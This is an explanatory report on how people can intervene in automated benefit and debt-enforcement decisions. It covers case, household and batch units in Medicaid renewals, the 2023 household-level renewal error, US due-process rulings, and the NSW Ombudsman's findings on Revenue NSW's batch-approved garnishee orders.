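# Case-level and batch-level human intervention in automated eligibility decisions

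## How automated eligibility decisions are made and where people can intervene

Governments and insurers use computer systems to help decide who gets a benefit, whose payments stop and who has to pay money back. Some systems do the whole job, from reading the form to issuing the payment, while others do part of it and leave the rest to staff. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, covers systems that make a decision, recommend one, prepare a preliminary assessment, or only gather facts by comparing one set of records with another.

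Automatic case closure is common in Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Brooks, Tolbert and colleagues (2026), in *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies*, surveyed state officials and found that systems in 44 states close a person's case automatically if no renewal information has arrived around the renewal date. Fifteen states use AI in eligibility and enrolment, mostly for modest tasks such as looking up policy for caseworkers or reading income figures off uploaded documents. The workload will grow from January 2027, when most states must start checking that adults in the programme's expansion group meet a work requirement or qualify for an exemption, and must renew those adults' coverage every six months. Many states want to automate these checks where they can, according to *Survey Offers Early Look at States' Differing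 Approaches* (2026), a release from KFF, the health policy organisation that ran the survey.

An automated system that makes a mistake can repeat it quickly. *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), from OPC, the office that drafts Australia's federal legislation, lists "a large volume of inaccurate decisions made in a short period" among the risks of automation. The central question about human control of these systems is whether an official who notices a problem with some decisions can act on those alone or only on the whole batch. This also matters to the people affected, because each of them needs a way to get one result changed.

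### One claim, from form to appeal

Lorna Pike, an invented claimant, loses her warehouse job and applies for unemployment insurance, the US programme for workers who lose a job through no fault of their own. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a claim proceeds. The worker explains how the job ended, the state agency notifies the employer, and an adjudicator decides whether the worker earned enough in the qualifying period and left for a reason the law accepts. If the worker's and employer's accounts conflict, the adjudicator has to question one or both, which can take weeks. Pike's claim is a *case*, meaning one person's claim, renewal or payment that the agency must decide under the rules that apply to that person.

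While the agency is collecting data, the simplest intervention is a correction. If Pike enters the wrong leaving date, she or a clerk can fix it, which affects only her case. A badly worded question on the form will mislead many applicants, and only whoever controls the form can fix it.

Next comes data matching, in which the agency's system compares Pike's answers with outside records. A hotel chain's wage report wrongly shows her Social Security number on its current payroll because one column in the file has shifted by a row. The Commonwealth Ombudsman warns that outdated or unchecked third-party data like this can enter a decision without any officer examining it. The Ombudsman's guide recommends that the workflow prompt staff to get fresh information before anyone decides. Programmes differ in how they treat a match. Brooks and colleagues report that a 2025 US law requires state Medicaid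 agencies to check enrollees against a federal file of deaths at least quarterly. The agencies may treat a match as fact without contacting the person, but they must restore coverage if the person turns out to be alive.

A clerk who spots Pike's problem at this stage could remove the hotel record from her file, which would affect only her case. Asking the hotel for a corrected report would help everyone whose claim relied on the original. Switching off the wage match would change how the agency handles every claim in the programme, including those where the match is right.

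The system then applies fixed rules, a statistical score, or both. Fixed rules are conditions that people wrote in advance, such as a rule to pay a claimant who earned more than the minimum and has no current employer. The Ombudsman advises agencies to link each rule to the section of the Act behind it, so that others can check the rule against the law. A statistical score comes from software that finds patterns in past cases and estimates, for example, how closely a new claim resembles earlier frauds. The agency picks a threshold and treats claims that score above it differently. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report on human oversight in public benefits, notes that some assessments award applicants "points" by a fixed formula. These formulas are rules, even though they produce a number, and they stay the same until a person edits them.

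The distinction between rules and scores affects what an official can do. A mistaken rule produces the same error for everyone whose facts trigger it, so the agency can in principle list the affected cases. Scores may be accurate on average and still wrong about Pike, with no identifiable error to correct. Her score gives staff a reason to look at her claim but does not establish that she did anything wrong. Changing the rule or the score threshold affects all later cases, but earlier results stand unless the agency reruns them. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban nonetheless discuss the two kinds of system together because, when either fails, the harm tends to be large, the cause hard to trace and the result hard to contest.

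Some questions suit neither method well because they call for judgement about particular circumstances, such as OPC's example of whether someone made "reasonable efforts". Australian parliamentary committees look for provisions under which a system might apply preset criteria to decisions an official should make on the merits of each case. The Ombudsman tells agencies to avoid automating such discretion until they have independent legal advice, because the courts have not settled whether a person must always exercise it.

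Pike's claim is simpler. The hotel record shows a current employer, so the system proposes a refusal. Her claim is one of 6,000 in that night's *batch*, the set of cases that the system processes or submits for approval together. Three hundred of them carry the same wage-match flag and form a *cohort*, a set of cases that share a feature, whether or not they go through in one batch. Forty of the 300 rest on the hotel's report. To a supervisor who has heard about the slipped column, these are *doubtful cases*, meaning cases where there is a specific reason to think the result may be wrong. The slip gives Pike a job she does not have, but it could also hide someone else's real job.

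The supervisor's options at this point have names:

- An *override* replaces the system's result in a single case with a human decision.
- *Escalation* sends a single case out of the automated path to a person with the power to decide it.
- A *hold* pauses a result before it takes effect, or suspends payments already under way, while someone checks.
- A *partial hold* covers only some cases in a batch, such as the forty, or only part of one person's payment.

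The supervisor can use each of these only if the software allows it and the job carries the authority. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban describe several roles a person may have in a single decision. A reviewer may receive a finished result and keep or change it, or may treat the system's output as one input to their own decision. In other cases, staff only enter information and the system makes the final determination. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban's test for oversight is whether people have actual power to intercede, which includes the power to monitor, modify, suspend or end the system's use.

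At the approval stage, the supervisor may have a single button for *batch approval*, one human act that approves or rejects every case in a batch, here all 6,000. Legal responsibility does not depend on how closely anyone looked at the cases. OPC explains that under Australian policy, a law that authorises automated decisions must name a natural person, by title, who is ultimately responsible for them, usually a minister or the head of an agency. That person is responsible for Pike's refusal, but the requirement does not ensure that anyone reviews her file.

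Successful claims then go into a payment file, the list of payees and amounts that the agency sends out for payment. Stopping the run at this point would not help Pike, who is not in the file. It would delay money for thousands of people whose claims nobody doubts, but it would also stop any payment wrongly approved because of the hotel's error.

Agencies can also build finer controls that stop automatic closure for individual cases and let the others go ahead. In Medicaid, automatic closure sometimes cuts off people whose renewal papers have arrived but are still waiting for a caseworker. Brooks and colleagues found that 38 states, up from 33 in 2025, flag papers arriving by any route and take those cases out of automatic closure.

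Pike re-enters the process when she gets the notice. Its usefulness depends on whether it names the hotel or just states that she is ineligible, and on how long she has to reply. In Medicaid, when data from another programme suggest that someone no longer qualifies, a state must send a termination notice at least ten days before closing the case; only nine states allow thirty days or more for a response. From 10 December 2026, Australia will require organisations under its Privacy Act to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of substantially automated decisions that significantly affect people. These general descriptions won't explain what happened in a particular claim.

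If Pike appeals, she gets a hearing before an administrative law judge, an official who hears disputes over agency decisions. The decision's *contestability*, her practical ability to challenge it and have it changed, depends on her understanding the notice, meeting the deadline and finding proof that she never worked at the hotel. Winning would change only her case. The decisions about the other thirty-nine people would stand unless they also appealed or someone at the agency traced the fault to the hotel's report.

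### Granting, refusing, suspending and recovering

Mistaken grants and mistaken refusals harm different people. When an agency pays someone who does not qualify, it may never recover the public money. When it wrongly refuses or suspends payment, the claimant immediately goes without income and has to start the correction process. In recovery cases, the agency demands repayment of money the person may have spent months ago.

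Ho and colleagues cite a federal estimate of $100 billion to $135 billion in fraudulent unemployment payments during the pandemic, 11% to 15% of the total, when staff were overwhelmed. They also report that 45% of food assistance denials in 2023 were improper, up from 34% in 2019. That figure includes procedural faults such as inadequate notice, so it does not mean that 45% of the people refused were eligible. Nor does it measure the effect of automation alone, because staff must interview applicants. Michigan's automated fraud detection system for unemployment insurance offers more direct evidence. It accused nearly 40,000 applicants, and 93% of the accusations were wrong.

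States have automated some kinds of decisions more than others. An earlier KFF survey found that 13 states could not process new Medicaid applications automatically in real time, whereas 44 now close cases automatically. The comparison is slightly unfair because states have also automated many renewals in the enrollee's favour. The type of decision still matters, because a hold that delays a closure protects the enrollee, while one that delays a first payment can cause the hardship the programme exists to prevent.

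### *Goldberg v. Kelly* and *Mathews v. Eldridge*

In the US, the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments forbid government from depriving a person of property without "due process of law". Two Supreme Court decisions from the 1970s established what that requires of an agency before it stops someone's benefits.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how New York City ended welfare payments. A caseworker with doubts about a recipient's eligibility first had to discuss them with that person. If the doubts remained and a supervisor agreed, the city sent a letter giving its reasons for ending payments, and the recipient had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file. The recipient could send a written statement but not appear in person. A full hearing was available only after payments had stopped. State rules required that hearing within ten working days of a request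 and a decision within twelve more, but the Court noted that officials did not meet these deadlines.

The Court held that the hearing had to take place before aid was stopped. Someone on welfare has no other resources, so stopping aid during a dispute may remove "the very means by which to live while he waits", and a person looking for food is poorly placed to fight a bureaucracy. The hearing need not be a full trial, but the recipient must get timely notice with detailed reasons, a chance to speak and to question adverse witnesses, and permission to bring a lawyer. The decision-maker must be impartial, must not have taken part in the decision under review, and must give reasons based on the rules and the evidence at the hearing. Written statements were not enough, because many recipients could not write effectively and the caseworker who might speak for them had usually gathered the evidence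 against them.

The majority accepted that the state would pay some ineligible people in the meantime and would probably not recover the money. Justice Black, one of three dissenters, thought it indefensible that the government would have to keep paying money it did not owe, even to people who had obtained it by fraud.

Six years later the Court declined to extend the rule to disability insurance. *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reproduces, concerned a man whose benefits stopped after a state agency reviewed his questionnaire and medical reports. The agency had told him its tentative conclusion and invited more evidence, and he had replied in writing. By six votes to two the Court found this sufficient, with a full hearing to follow later if he wanted one. It weighed three factors:

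1. the private interest that the official action will affect;
2. the risk of a wrongful deprivation under the existing procedure, and the probable value of further safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the money and staff time that further safeguards would take.

The Court expected less hardship than in *Goldberg* because disability benefits do not depend on financial need, though it acknowledged that a worker could wait more than a year for a final decision. It also reasoned that medical reports are well suited to written review, and that recipients could see their files and respond to them. Hearings on demand would be expensive, since nearly everyone would ask for one if payments continued until it took place.

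The Court wrote that the risk of error shapes due process rules "as applied to the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", so a procedure can pass the test even if it handles an unusual case badly. Ho and colleagues argue that the second factor obliges agencies to measure an automated system's risk of error, because nobody can weigh that risk without measuring it. They say agencies have neglected this obligation, and that adopting AI without evaluation probably violates due process. The Court's treatment of error figures in *Mathews* complicates their argument. The parties offered reversal rates from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which cases they counted, and the Court gave the figures little weight, partly because claimants could add new evidence on appeal. An audit that tests decisions on the evidence available at the time would avoid the objection about new evidence.

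Both rulings concern people already receiving benefits, so neither decides what Pike, a new applicant, is owed. They also do not address the supervisor's problem, which is how to remove forty doubtful cases from a batch of 6,000. New York's caseworkers and Eldridge's state agency reviewed eligibility one person at a time, and the dispute was over what each person could demand before the payments stopped. A right to a hearing does not give an official a way to remove the forty cases from the batch.

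## Individual, household, cohort and batch: the unit of a decision

Lorna Pike's unemployment claim depends on her own work record, so her case is easy to separate from others. Other benefits depend partly on the people a claimant lives with. A mother and son may fill in one form, share one income figure and appear in one computer file, but the agency may owe each of them a decision. If the software makes only one decision for both, an unanswered question about the mother can end the son's health coverage. In 2023, about 420,000 people in the US temporarily lost Medicaid coverage because of errors of this kind.

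### The units in a Medicaid renewal

An *individual* decision settles one person's case. A *household* is the group of people whose income or circumstances a programme's rules count together. An agency can arrange its cohorts and batches to suit its workload, but the law determines whether a benefit belongs to a person or a family. US agencies often call a household's shared file a "case", which makes it easy to miss that the file may contain several people's cases.

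One Medicaid renewal uses several of these units. The steps below come from two letters to state officials from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees the programme: *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023) and *Implementation of “Eligibility Redeterminations,” Section 71107* (2026).

| Step | Unit |
|---|---|
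| Starting renewals | A cohort of people whose coverage ends at the same time |
| Working out income | Each person's household |
| Deciding who still qualifies | One person |
| Asking for missing information | Only the people whose eligibility is still unclear |
| Sending the result | One person, or several household members in a combined notice |
| Offering a hearing | Each person whose coverage the state plans to end |

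People in a cohort start together but finish at different times, because the state can renew some from its own records but has to wait for others to reply. Charges are grouped differently, by family or by child. Brooks and colleagues report that Medicaid and CHIP, the Children's Health Insurance Program for families with somewhat higher incomes, cap a family's total out-of-pocket costs at 5% of its income. Of the eighteen states that charge premiums for children in CHIP, six set one premium per family and twelve charge for each child.

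Using different units at different steps is normal. Errors arise when an agency applies one person's result to someone else, or when it learns a fact that affects several people and acts on it for only one of them.

### Joint claims, siblings and shared addresses

A useful test for whether two people on the same form are separate cases is whether the agency could lawfully approve one and refuse the other.

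Some joint claims fail this test. Suppose a benefit pays couples one monthly sum based on their combined income. Ana and Tom claim it together, and a faulty wage record shows Tom with a second job. The agency cannot pay Ana correctly while it checks Tom's wages, because she has no separate amount. This is one case with two people, an exception to the usual rule of one person per case. Both need the notice and the right to appeal, since the mistake costs them both money. If the programme also pays single people, and the agency doubts whether Tom still lives with Ana, she may have a claim of her own, which the agency would also need to decide.

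Siblings usually have separate cases even when every fact about their parents is the same. Suppose a girl qualifies for Medicaid through her family's income and her brother through a disability. The two routes need different evidence, and some state systems won't automatically renew a file that combines them, according to *Individual/household determinations*, a guide from the US Digital Service, a federal technology team. The girl then has to complete paperwork because of her brother's category. Immigration papers can cause the same problem. Under rules from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a state may not end the girl's coverage because a document needed only for her brother is missing.

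People who share an address may have nothing else in common. If Pike rents a room in a flat with two strangers, the three of them form a cohort in a search for addresses with multiple claims, but they are a household only under a rule that counts their money together. The shared address might be a good reason to ask questions, but the three claims remain separate. Medicaid determines each person's household separately, so even relatives who live together can have different households.

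### The Medicaid household error of 2023

During the pandemic Congress gave states extra money on condition that they kept people enrolled in Medicaid. Enrolment grew from about 63.8 million in February 2020 to 86.2 million three years later, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Medicaid Eligibility* (2024). From April 2023 states could end coverage again and had to recheck everyone's eligibility. By that September more than seven million people had lost coverage, according to KFF figures reported by Healthcare Dive. In the states with data, 73% of the removals were for procedural reasons, such as an unreturned form, rather than because the state had found the person ineligible.

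Federal rules are meant to spare people that form where possible. A state must first check information it already holds, such as wage records, and renew anyone who still qualifies on that evidence. The state has to attempt this *ex parte*, or automatic, renewal for each person, but many systems attempted it for the household instead.

USDS first found the defect while helping several states with their systems, and its guide lists the signs. A flag on one person may block everyone in the file. The software may apply the lowest income limit in the file, usually the adult's, to the children as well. In some systems, programmers added a filter that removes whole files before the eligibility rules run, to guard against suspected faults in those rules. Everyone in the removed files then has to return a form to stay covered.

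CMS illustrated the correct procedure with a fictional family. Maria is 35 and her son John is 4. Their state covers adults with incomes up to 133% of the federal poverty level and children up to 210%. According to the state's records, the family's income is 200% of that level.

1. The state compares 200% with John's limit of 210% and renews his coverage. Maria does not have to do anything for him.
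2. It compares 200% with Maria's limit of 133% and cannot renew her. It sends a form that asks only for what it needs to decide her eligibility, and gives her at least 30 days to reply.
3. If she does not reply, the state can end her coverage, after at least ten days' notice and with the right to a hearing. John stays covered.

A household-level system stops checking once it finds that income is over the adult limit. It sends Maria a form covering both her and John, and if she does not return it, both lose coverage. She might well ignore the form if she knows she earns too much to qualify. John would then lose coverage even though no one has found him ineligible and the state's records show that he qualifies.

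Children were especially likely to be affected by the error because their income limits are much higher than those for adults. CMS put the median limit for children across the states at 255% of the poverty level, while most states set the adult limit at 133% or lower. CMS also found the error in households where one member still had to send the state a document and the others did not.

The requirement was old, but CMS had not previously detected that states were breaking it, and some states believed they complied. Illinois officials told GAO that they had not read federal guidance as requiring a check of each individual, so the state had programmed its system to check households. Testing that system against its specification would presumably have missed the error, because the specification used the wrong unit.

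CMS wrote to every state on 30 August 2023. Its *Preliminary Overview of State Assessments* (2023) lists 29 states and Washington, D.C. that had reported the problem or were still restoring coverage by 21 September. The same day, CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) announced that nearly 500,000 people would regain coverage. That was an early estimate. Five states were still working out their numbers, and Pennsylvania, one of two states with more than 100,000 affected, had counted households instead of people. GAO later put the figure at roughly 420,000 people in 28 states. Another state had corrected the fault before anyone lost coverage.

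### Pausing, reinstating and repairing

CMS ordered states with the fault to stop procedural terminations for the people the fault affected, reinstate those already cut off, repair their systems, and protect people by other means until the repairs were finished. States had to backdate the reinstated coverage to the day it ended, and could not ask people to prove that they had been eligible in the meantime. Backdated coverage can pay a medical bill, but it doesn't help someone who put off seeing a doctor. CMS officials told GAO that by January 2024 states had reinstated everyone affected.

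The remedy covered more people when a state could not identify which individuals were affected. If a state could not quickly identify the affected members of a household, it had to reinstate the whole household, which could include an adult who no longer qualified. A state that chose to suspend renewals during the repair had to do so for all households with more than one member. If it could not accurately identify those households, it had to suspend every Medicaid renewal, including those of the many people the error did not affect. CMS required 15 of the states with the household error to pause procedural terminations.

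States could also correct individual results without waiting for new software. USDS suggested copying the live data into a test system before each monthly batch, running the eligibility check there, and searching the output for people whose coverage would wrongly end. Staff would renew those people in the live system and then run the batch. This works only if the system stores the relevant data for each person, and USDS warned that some systems store it only for the whole file.

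Its other suggestion was to let the faulty check run and send the household a form. If the household didn't return the form, staff would renew anyone who had qualified on the existing records and end coverage only for the rest. If the household returned it, staff would use the new information for everyone. CMS accepted a similar method as a stopgap. The method protects John only if staff review each case with an unreturned form before the state closes the file.

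### Renewal systems before the 2027 changes

By April 2024 every state with the household error had put some protection in place, but only some had made permanent repairs, and others were still renewing individuals by hand. *State Compliance with Medicaid and CHIP Renewal Requirements by December 31, 2026* (Tsai, 2024) set a timetable for fixing all renewal faults, including this one. Each state had to assess itself by the end of 2024 and supply evidence. States with faults then had to report progress every six months and comply fully by 31 December 2026.

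The share of Medicaid renewals that states complete automatically from existing data rose from about 30% in spring 2023 to over 55% by the end of the rechecking period, according to the National Association of Medicaid Directors. This leaves people with fewer forms to miss, but the figures do not show whether a system decides each person's eligibility separately.

The deadline falls one day before six-monthly renewals begin for most adults in the expansion group. Children generally stay on a yearly cycle. CMS's 2026 letter confirms that states must still decide each person's eligibility individually. It also warns that members of one household will often have different renewal dates, and that states may not shorten or extend anyone's coverage period to align them. A system that still treats the household as one unit would apply a single renewal date, which would be wrong for at least one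 member whenever their dates differ.

The government has since relaxed the work requirement that starts at the same time. States may take a grace period until 30 June 2027 to test and improve their systems without cutting people off for failing to meet it (Landi, *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*, 2026). They must still check whether people comply. States have until 11 December to decide, and about a dozen have said they will take the extra time (ABC News, *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements*, 2026). Iowa has declined it. A contractor that helps run several states' systems told the Associated Press that many states are prepared, but some are vulnerable because their computer systems are decades old or their plans are out of date.

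### The case for larger units

One advantage of deciding by household is that its members share an income. If Maria returns her form and it shows an income of 230% of the poverty level, John is over his limit too. CMS requires the state to reconsider him, and in its example he moves to CHIP, which covers children up to 250% in that state. In another CMS example, a father, Martin, sends in documents about a separate question that also show a higher household income. He and his wife Tina lose coverage because both are now over the adult limit, while their daughter Susie is still under hers. A system that kept the three files separate could leave Tina covered by mistake. The system should share the new information across the household's files, then apply each person's own rules to it.

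Consistency is a weaker argument for household decisions. An agency should not use one income figure for a mother and another for her son without a reason. A single household decision prevents that, but so does a shared income record. If Maria and John then get different results from the same figure, the difference follows from the law, which sets different limits for adults and children.

Paperwork is a more serious concern. A family can manage one form and one renewal date more easily than several, and the 2027 schedule will make the paperwork harder for many families. CMS lets states process relatives together when their coverage periods match, and send one notice for the household. But a state may then delay telling one relative that they are covered until it has decided about another. Automatic renewal helps more, because a person whose records are sufficient has no form to return.

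Changing the unit in an old system is also expensive. CMS officials told GAO that such changes take a long time, often require new contracts and can have unintended effects on enrollees. These difficulties are a fair reason to use a stopgap for a while if it reaches the right people, but they do not justify ending a child's coverage because a parent's form is missing.

States may put Medicaid and food assistance questions on one renewal form, which saves families from giving the same answers twice. CMS says a state may not delay the Medicaid renewal because someone left out an answer that only the food programme needs.

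## Approving or rejecting a whole batch at once

Medicaid law requires a decision for each person, but this does not guarantee that someone looks at each file. Lorna Pike's supervisor could approve all 6,000 cases in the night's batch with one click, and the agency would record 6,000 decisions. Whether the supervisor actually made those decisions depends on what the law requires an official to consider and whether anyone can consider it for thousands of people at once.

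The NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW* (2024) investigates a case involving unpaid fines rather than benefits. It examines how Revenue NSW, the tax and debt agency of the Australian state of New South Wales, used orders to take money from people's bank accounts, and whether the officials who approved thousands of these orders a day were deciding anything.

### A nightly file of bank-account orders

A garnishee order requires someone who holds a debtor's money, such as a bank, to pay it to the creditor. Courts traditionally made these orders, but the New South Wales Fines Act 1996 lets Revenue NSW issue them itself, without warning the debtor first. By then, the debtor has usually received at least three notices about the fine. The state has also tried restricting their driving licence or vehicle registration, if they have one.

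Revenue NSW staff originally issued the orders by hand, completing 6,905 in 2010–11. An electronic link to the banks let the agency issue 1,517,748 in 2017–18. One person could be the subject of several orders, because the agency often did not know where someone banked and its software tried the four largest banks in turn. The NSW Ombudsman's *Appendices Revenue NSW* reports about 1.6 million orders for 2018–19, concerning roughly 237,500 people.

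From January 2016 no official approved the orders. Software chose the people by applying fixed rules to the agency's records, and sent the banks a file of names each night. At first an order could empty an account. People told the Ombudsman that they had found out about this at a shop till, or when they could not pay the fare home.

Revenue NSW responded by changing the rules. From August 2016 it told banks to leave at least A$447.70 in each account, a minimum that had risen to A$587.50 by April 2024. In September 2018 it added a machine-learning model that estimated how likely each person was to be vulnerable, for example because of mental illness or homelessness, and it removed people who scored above 35% from the automated process. Complaints to the Ombudsman about garnishee orders fell from 214 in 2015–16 to 96 in 2017–18 and 40 in 2018–19.

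Human approval began in March 2019, after most of the drop in complaints. Complaints are a crude measure of hardship, but the timing suggests that improving the rules for everyone did more good than having an official approve the list.

In December 2018 the Ombudsman suggested that Revenue NSW get legal advice on whether the Act allowed automation. The agency added the signature instead, and later said that this made advice unnecessary. A delegate, an official authorised to use the agency head's powers, now had to approve a single "Check Summary Report" before the file went to the banks. The report for 23 March 2020 covered 7,386 people. It showed a traffic light for each of eleven conditions that everyone on the list had to meet, such as being aged 18 to 70, and for each of sixteen that ruled a person out, such as bankruptcy. If every light was green, the delegate approved the file.

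If a light was red, staff removed the case that had caused it, ran the report again and approved the rest. The delegate could therefore do more than approve or reject the whole batch. In the March 2020 report, the red light concerned a company, and staff passed its file to another team.

The report was a weak check because it tested much the same rules that the software had already used to choose the names. A red light meant a coding error or a mismatch between the two sets of rules, and the lights were almost always green. An old letter on someone's file, such as one describing an illness, would change nothing unless one of the rules covered it. Staff could easily remove a doubtful case once they knew about it, but the report gave them little help in finding one.

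Revenue NSW revised the report twice. In May 2021 it added five checks, including whether the person had applied for a payment plan and whether another method of enforcement was preferable. In March 2022, on the advice of the state's Crown Solicitor's Office, it added an explanation of every light and a tick box. Delegates ticked the box to confirm that they had read the report, knew they were not bound to follow the lights, and were satisfied that the Act authorised enforcement.

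### The Ombudsman's findings

The agency also used the system for other debts to the state, such as ambulance bills, under a separate law. The Ombudsman made findings on both uses.

| Debts and period | Approval | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Fines, January 2016 to March 2019 | None by a person | Contrary to law |
| Fines, March 2019 to March 2022 | Delegate, using the early reports | Wrong, because the system gave delegates no clear and complete basis for their decisions and kept a poor record of them |
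| Fines, since March 2022 | Delegate, using the fuller report and tick box | No adverse finding |
| Other state debts, March 2018 to March 2019 | None by a person | Contrary to law |
| Other state debts, March 2019 to March 2020 | Delegate, using the early report | Wrong, because of an unacceptable risk of breaking the law |

The Ombudsman did not conclude that the fines orders from 2019 to 2022 were unlawful, because delegates might have thought properly about what they were approving even though the report did little to help them. Revenue NSW said that the delegates had the right training and understood the law, and the Ombudsman had no direct evidence against this, such as testimony from delegates that they approved the lists as a matter of routine. It was much harder to prove that an official had not thought about a decision than to prove from documents that the system was poor.

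### Batching and rubber-stamping

No court has ruled on the system, so the legal position rests on competing legal opinions. The barrister James Emmett wrote three for the Ombudsman, the first two with Myles Pulsford and the last with Erin O'Connor Jardine. After the investigation began, Revenue NSW obtained an opinion that the state's Solicitor General, Michael Sexton, wrote with Zelie Heger.

They start from the same argument. The Act allows a garnishee order only if the decision-maker is "satisfied" that enforcement is authorised. Being satisfied is a state of mind, so a person has to reach it. For this reason alone, the fully automatic system of 2016 did not comply with the Act.

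Both sides also accept that one person can be satisfied about many debtors at once. Under the Act, the official has to establish only a few facts about each debtor in this system: that the agency served notice of the enforcement order, that the fine is still unpaid, and that 21 days have passed since the agency asked the transport authority to impose sanctions. Enforcement is then at least the expected result, and the Act does not require the agency to invite the debtor's comments first. If these facts are true of everyone on a list, the official can reason about the list as a whole.

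Both sides reject rubber-stamping, which means approving a system's output without considering whether it is right. An official who approves the orders only because the lights are green has not exercised the power. Emmett and Pulsford add that splitting the output into separate lights makes no difference if the official still approves just because they are green.

### What the official must consider

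The first disagreement is over how much freedom the official has. Under the Act, enforcement "is to be taken" once the conditions are met, but the agency "may" make a garnishee order. Emmett and Pulsford first read this as making enforcement compulsory. After a 2021 ruling on similar wording in a child-protection law, they came to prefer the view that Parliament expected enforcement but let officials decline it.

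Sexton and Heger think it is compulsory unless the agency uses one of the Act's specific alternatives, such as writing off the fine. The Act sets conditions for a write-off, and a general freedom to do nothing would let officials bypass those conditions. Each side concedes that the other has reasonable arguments. This matters for batches because an official with more freedom has more to consider in each case.

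They also disagree about whether the official must consider alternatives to a bank order. The Act allows the agency to have property seized or to register a charge on the debtor's land instead. Emmett and Pulsford hold that the official must choose between these methods, so approving a list of bank orders means deciding that a bank order is the right method for the people on it. Sexton and Heger find nothing in the Act that requires a comparison, and add that comparing the methods in every case could mean investigating what each debtor owns.

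The dispute most relevant to doubtful cases is about unread files. Emmett and Pulsford would let the official leave the files closed only if the official has considered what kind of information they contain and reasonably concluded that it would not change the decision. In one of their examples, an official who would make the order whatever the debtor's age does not need to look it up. This is a fairly modest demand, since the official has to think about types of information but does not have to open 7,386 files.

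Sexton and Heger see no basis for it in the Act. They think an official may rely on a summary of the facts prepared by staff or software, and need not consider what the summary leaves out. But if a person has applied for more time, a write-off or a way to work off the fine, they say the agency should consider that application first. They also accept that an order could be invalid if the file held something that fairness required the official to consider, such as a letter from the debtor, though they think the risk is low.

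The Ombudsman still recommended that Revenue NSW identify any submissions from debtors and either send those cases for manual handling or flag them for the delegate to read before approving the orders. A doubt raised in a debtor's letter could then lead to their case being taken out of the batch.

A later ruling from Australia's highest court gives Sexton and Heger some support. They had to distinguish a Federal Court decision that a minister considering one man's visa could not rely on his department's summary of what the man had written. The High Court of Australia overturned that decision in *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024). The High Court of Australia (2024) said in a public statement that a minister may read a summary alone, provided it is accurate and fully covers the essential content. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Departmental advice in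 ministerial decision making*, a legal commentary, the judgment restated orthodox principles.

The ruling helps less with a traffic-light report than it might seem to, because the minister had a summary of what one person had said. A delegate who sees a green light learns that 7,386 people passed a test, but not what any of them said.

The last dispute is about proof. Emmett and O'Connor Jardine thought that even the 2022 report did not show that delegates understood the process, including how little information they had. Sexton and Heger regard the ticked box as initial evidence that the delegate read and understood the report. Anyone challenging an order would have to prove otherwise, for example by showing how little time the delegate had for a long document. Few debtors could find that out, and few would have reason to try because, as the NSW Ombudsman points out, someone who overturned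 an order would still owe the fine.

### High volume as a reason for reading less

Sexton and Heger saw no limit in principle on the number of people an official could consider at one time. But they warned that a court might disagree, particularly if the number was large, because it might find it "artificial" to say that anyone can engage in a mental process about thousands of debtors at once. Their reasoning depends on the debtors' cases being alike in the respects that matter. If they are, 7,000 cases require no more thought than seven. But a larger batch is more likely to include a case that differs in a way the rules do not capture.

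Sexton and Heger relied on the high volume of decisions to argue that officials need not compare methods of enforcement, consider writing off a debt on their own initiative, or read the files. The Ombudsman also objected to this reasoning, because the volume was so high only after Revenue NSW had automated the process. Using that volume as evidence that Parliament never intended officials to look closely would be circular, unless the work was bound to be high-volume from the start.

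The history of the Act gives the objection some support. Ministers and members did not mention garnishee orders when they debated the bill in 1996. They expected licence suspensions to make many people pay, and talked about sheriffs seizing property after the agency had assessed each matter. But Parliament passed the reform partly because many people had unpaid fines, so it probably expected a lot of enforcement of some kind. Sexton and Heger also have arguments from the wording of the Act that do not depend on volume, so the objection weakens their case on unread files but does not defeat it.

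The Ombudsman nevertheless based the findings on Sexton and Heger's opinion. The questions were finely balanced, an agency can reasonably rely on its Solicitor General, and Sexton and Heger had been able to answer the earlier opinions, while the lawyers who wrote those had not seen theirs. These are good reasons not to condemn Revenue NSW, but they do not show that a court would agree with Sexton and Heger.

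### Applying the argument to benefits

An agency that wanted to refuse or stop benefits in batches could not simply apply this reasoning, because several of its premises come from the Fines Act and benefit laws often differ on those points.

Whether a person must make the decision depends on the wording of the law. If a benefit law requires an official to be "satisfied" that a claimant qualifies, the New South Wales reasoning suggests that a person must reach that view. A legislature can remove this requirement. Emmett and Pulsford suggested that Parliament could amend the Fines Act so that the power depended on a fact instead of an official's opinion of it, and some Australian laws already authorise automated decisions. Under such a law, a batch approval might have no legal function, though it could still catch mistakes.

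The premise that nobody has to hear from the person first is the worst fit for benefits. The recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly* and *Mathews v. Eldridge* could all respond, at least in writing, before their payments stopped. Once people can respond, their files contain different explanations. If Pike writes that she has never worked for the hotel, her case no longer matches that of a claimant who did work there, even though both have the same wage-match flag. An official who rejects the two together has to ignore her letter or assume it makes no difference.

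Sexton and Heger also relied on the debtor's earlier opportunities to object, from asking for a review of the fine to taking it to court. Someone whose benefit stops after a data match may have had only one letter. Sexton and Heger added that the agency can cancel an order for any good reason and refund money in cases of hardship, but a refund months later comes too late to cover the current month's rent for someone living on a benefit.

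An agency can be wrong about whether the cases in a batch are alike. The systems behind the Medicaid household error of 2023 treated parents and children alike, although the law distinguished between them. An official approving those closures as a batch would have seen nothing wrong.

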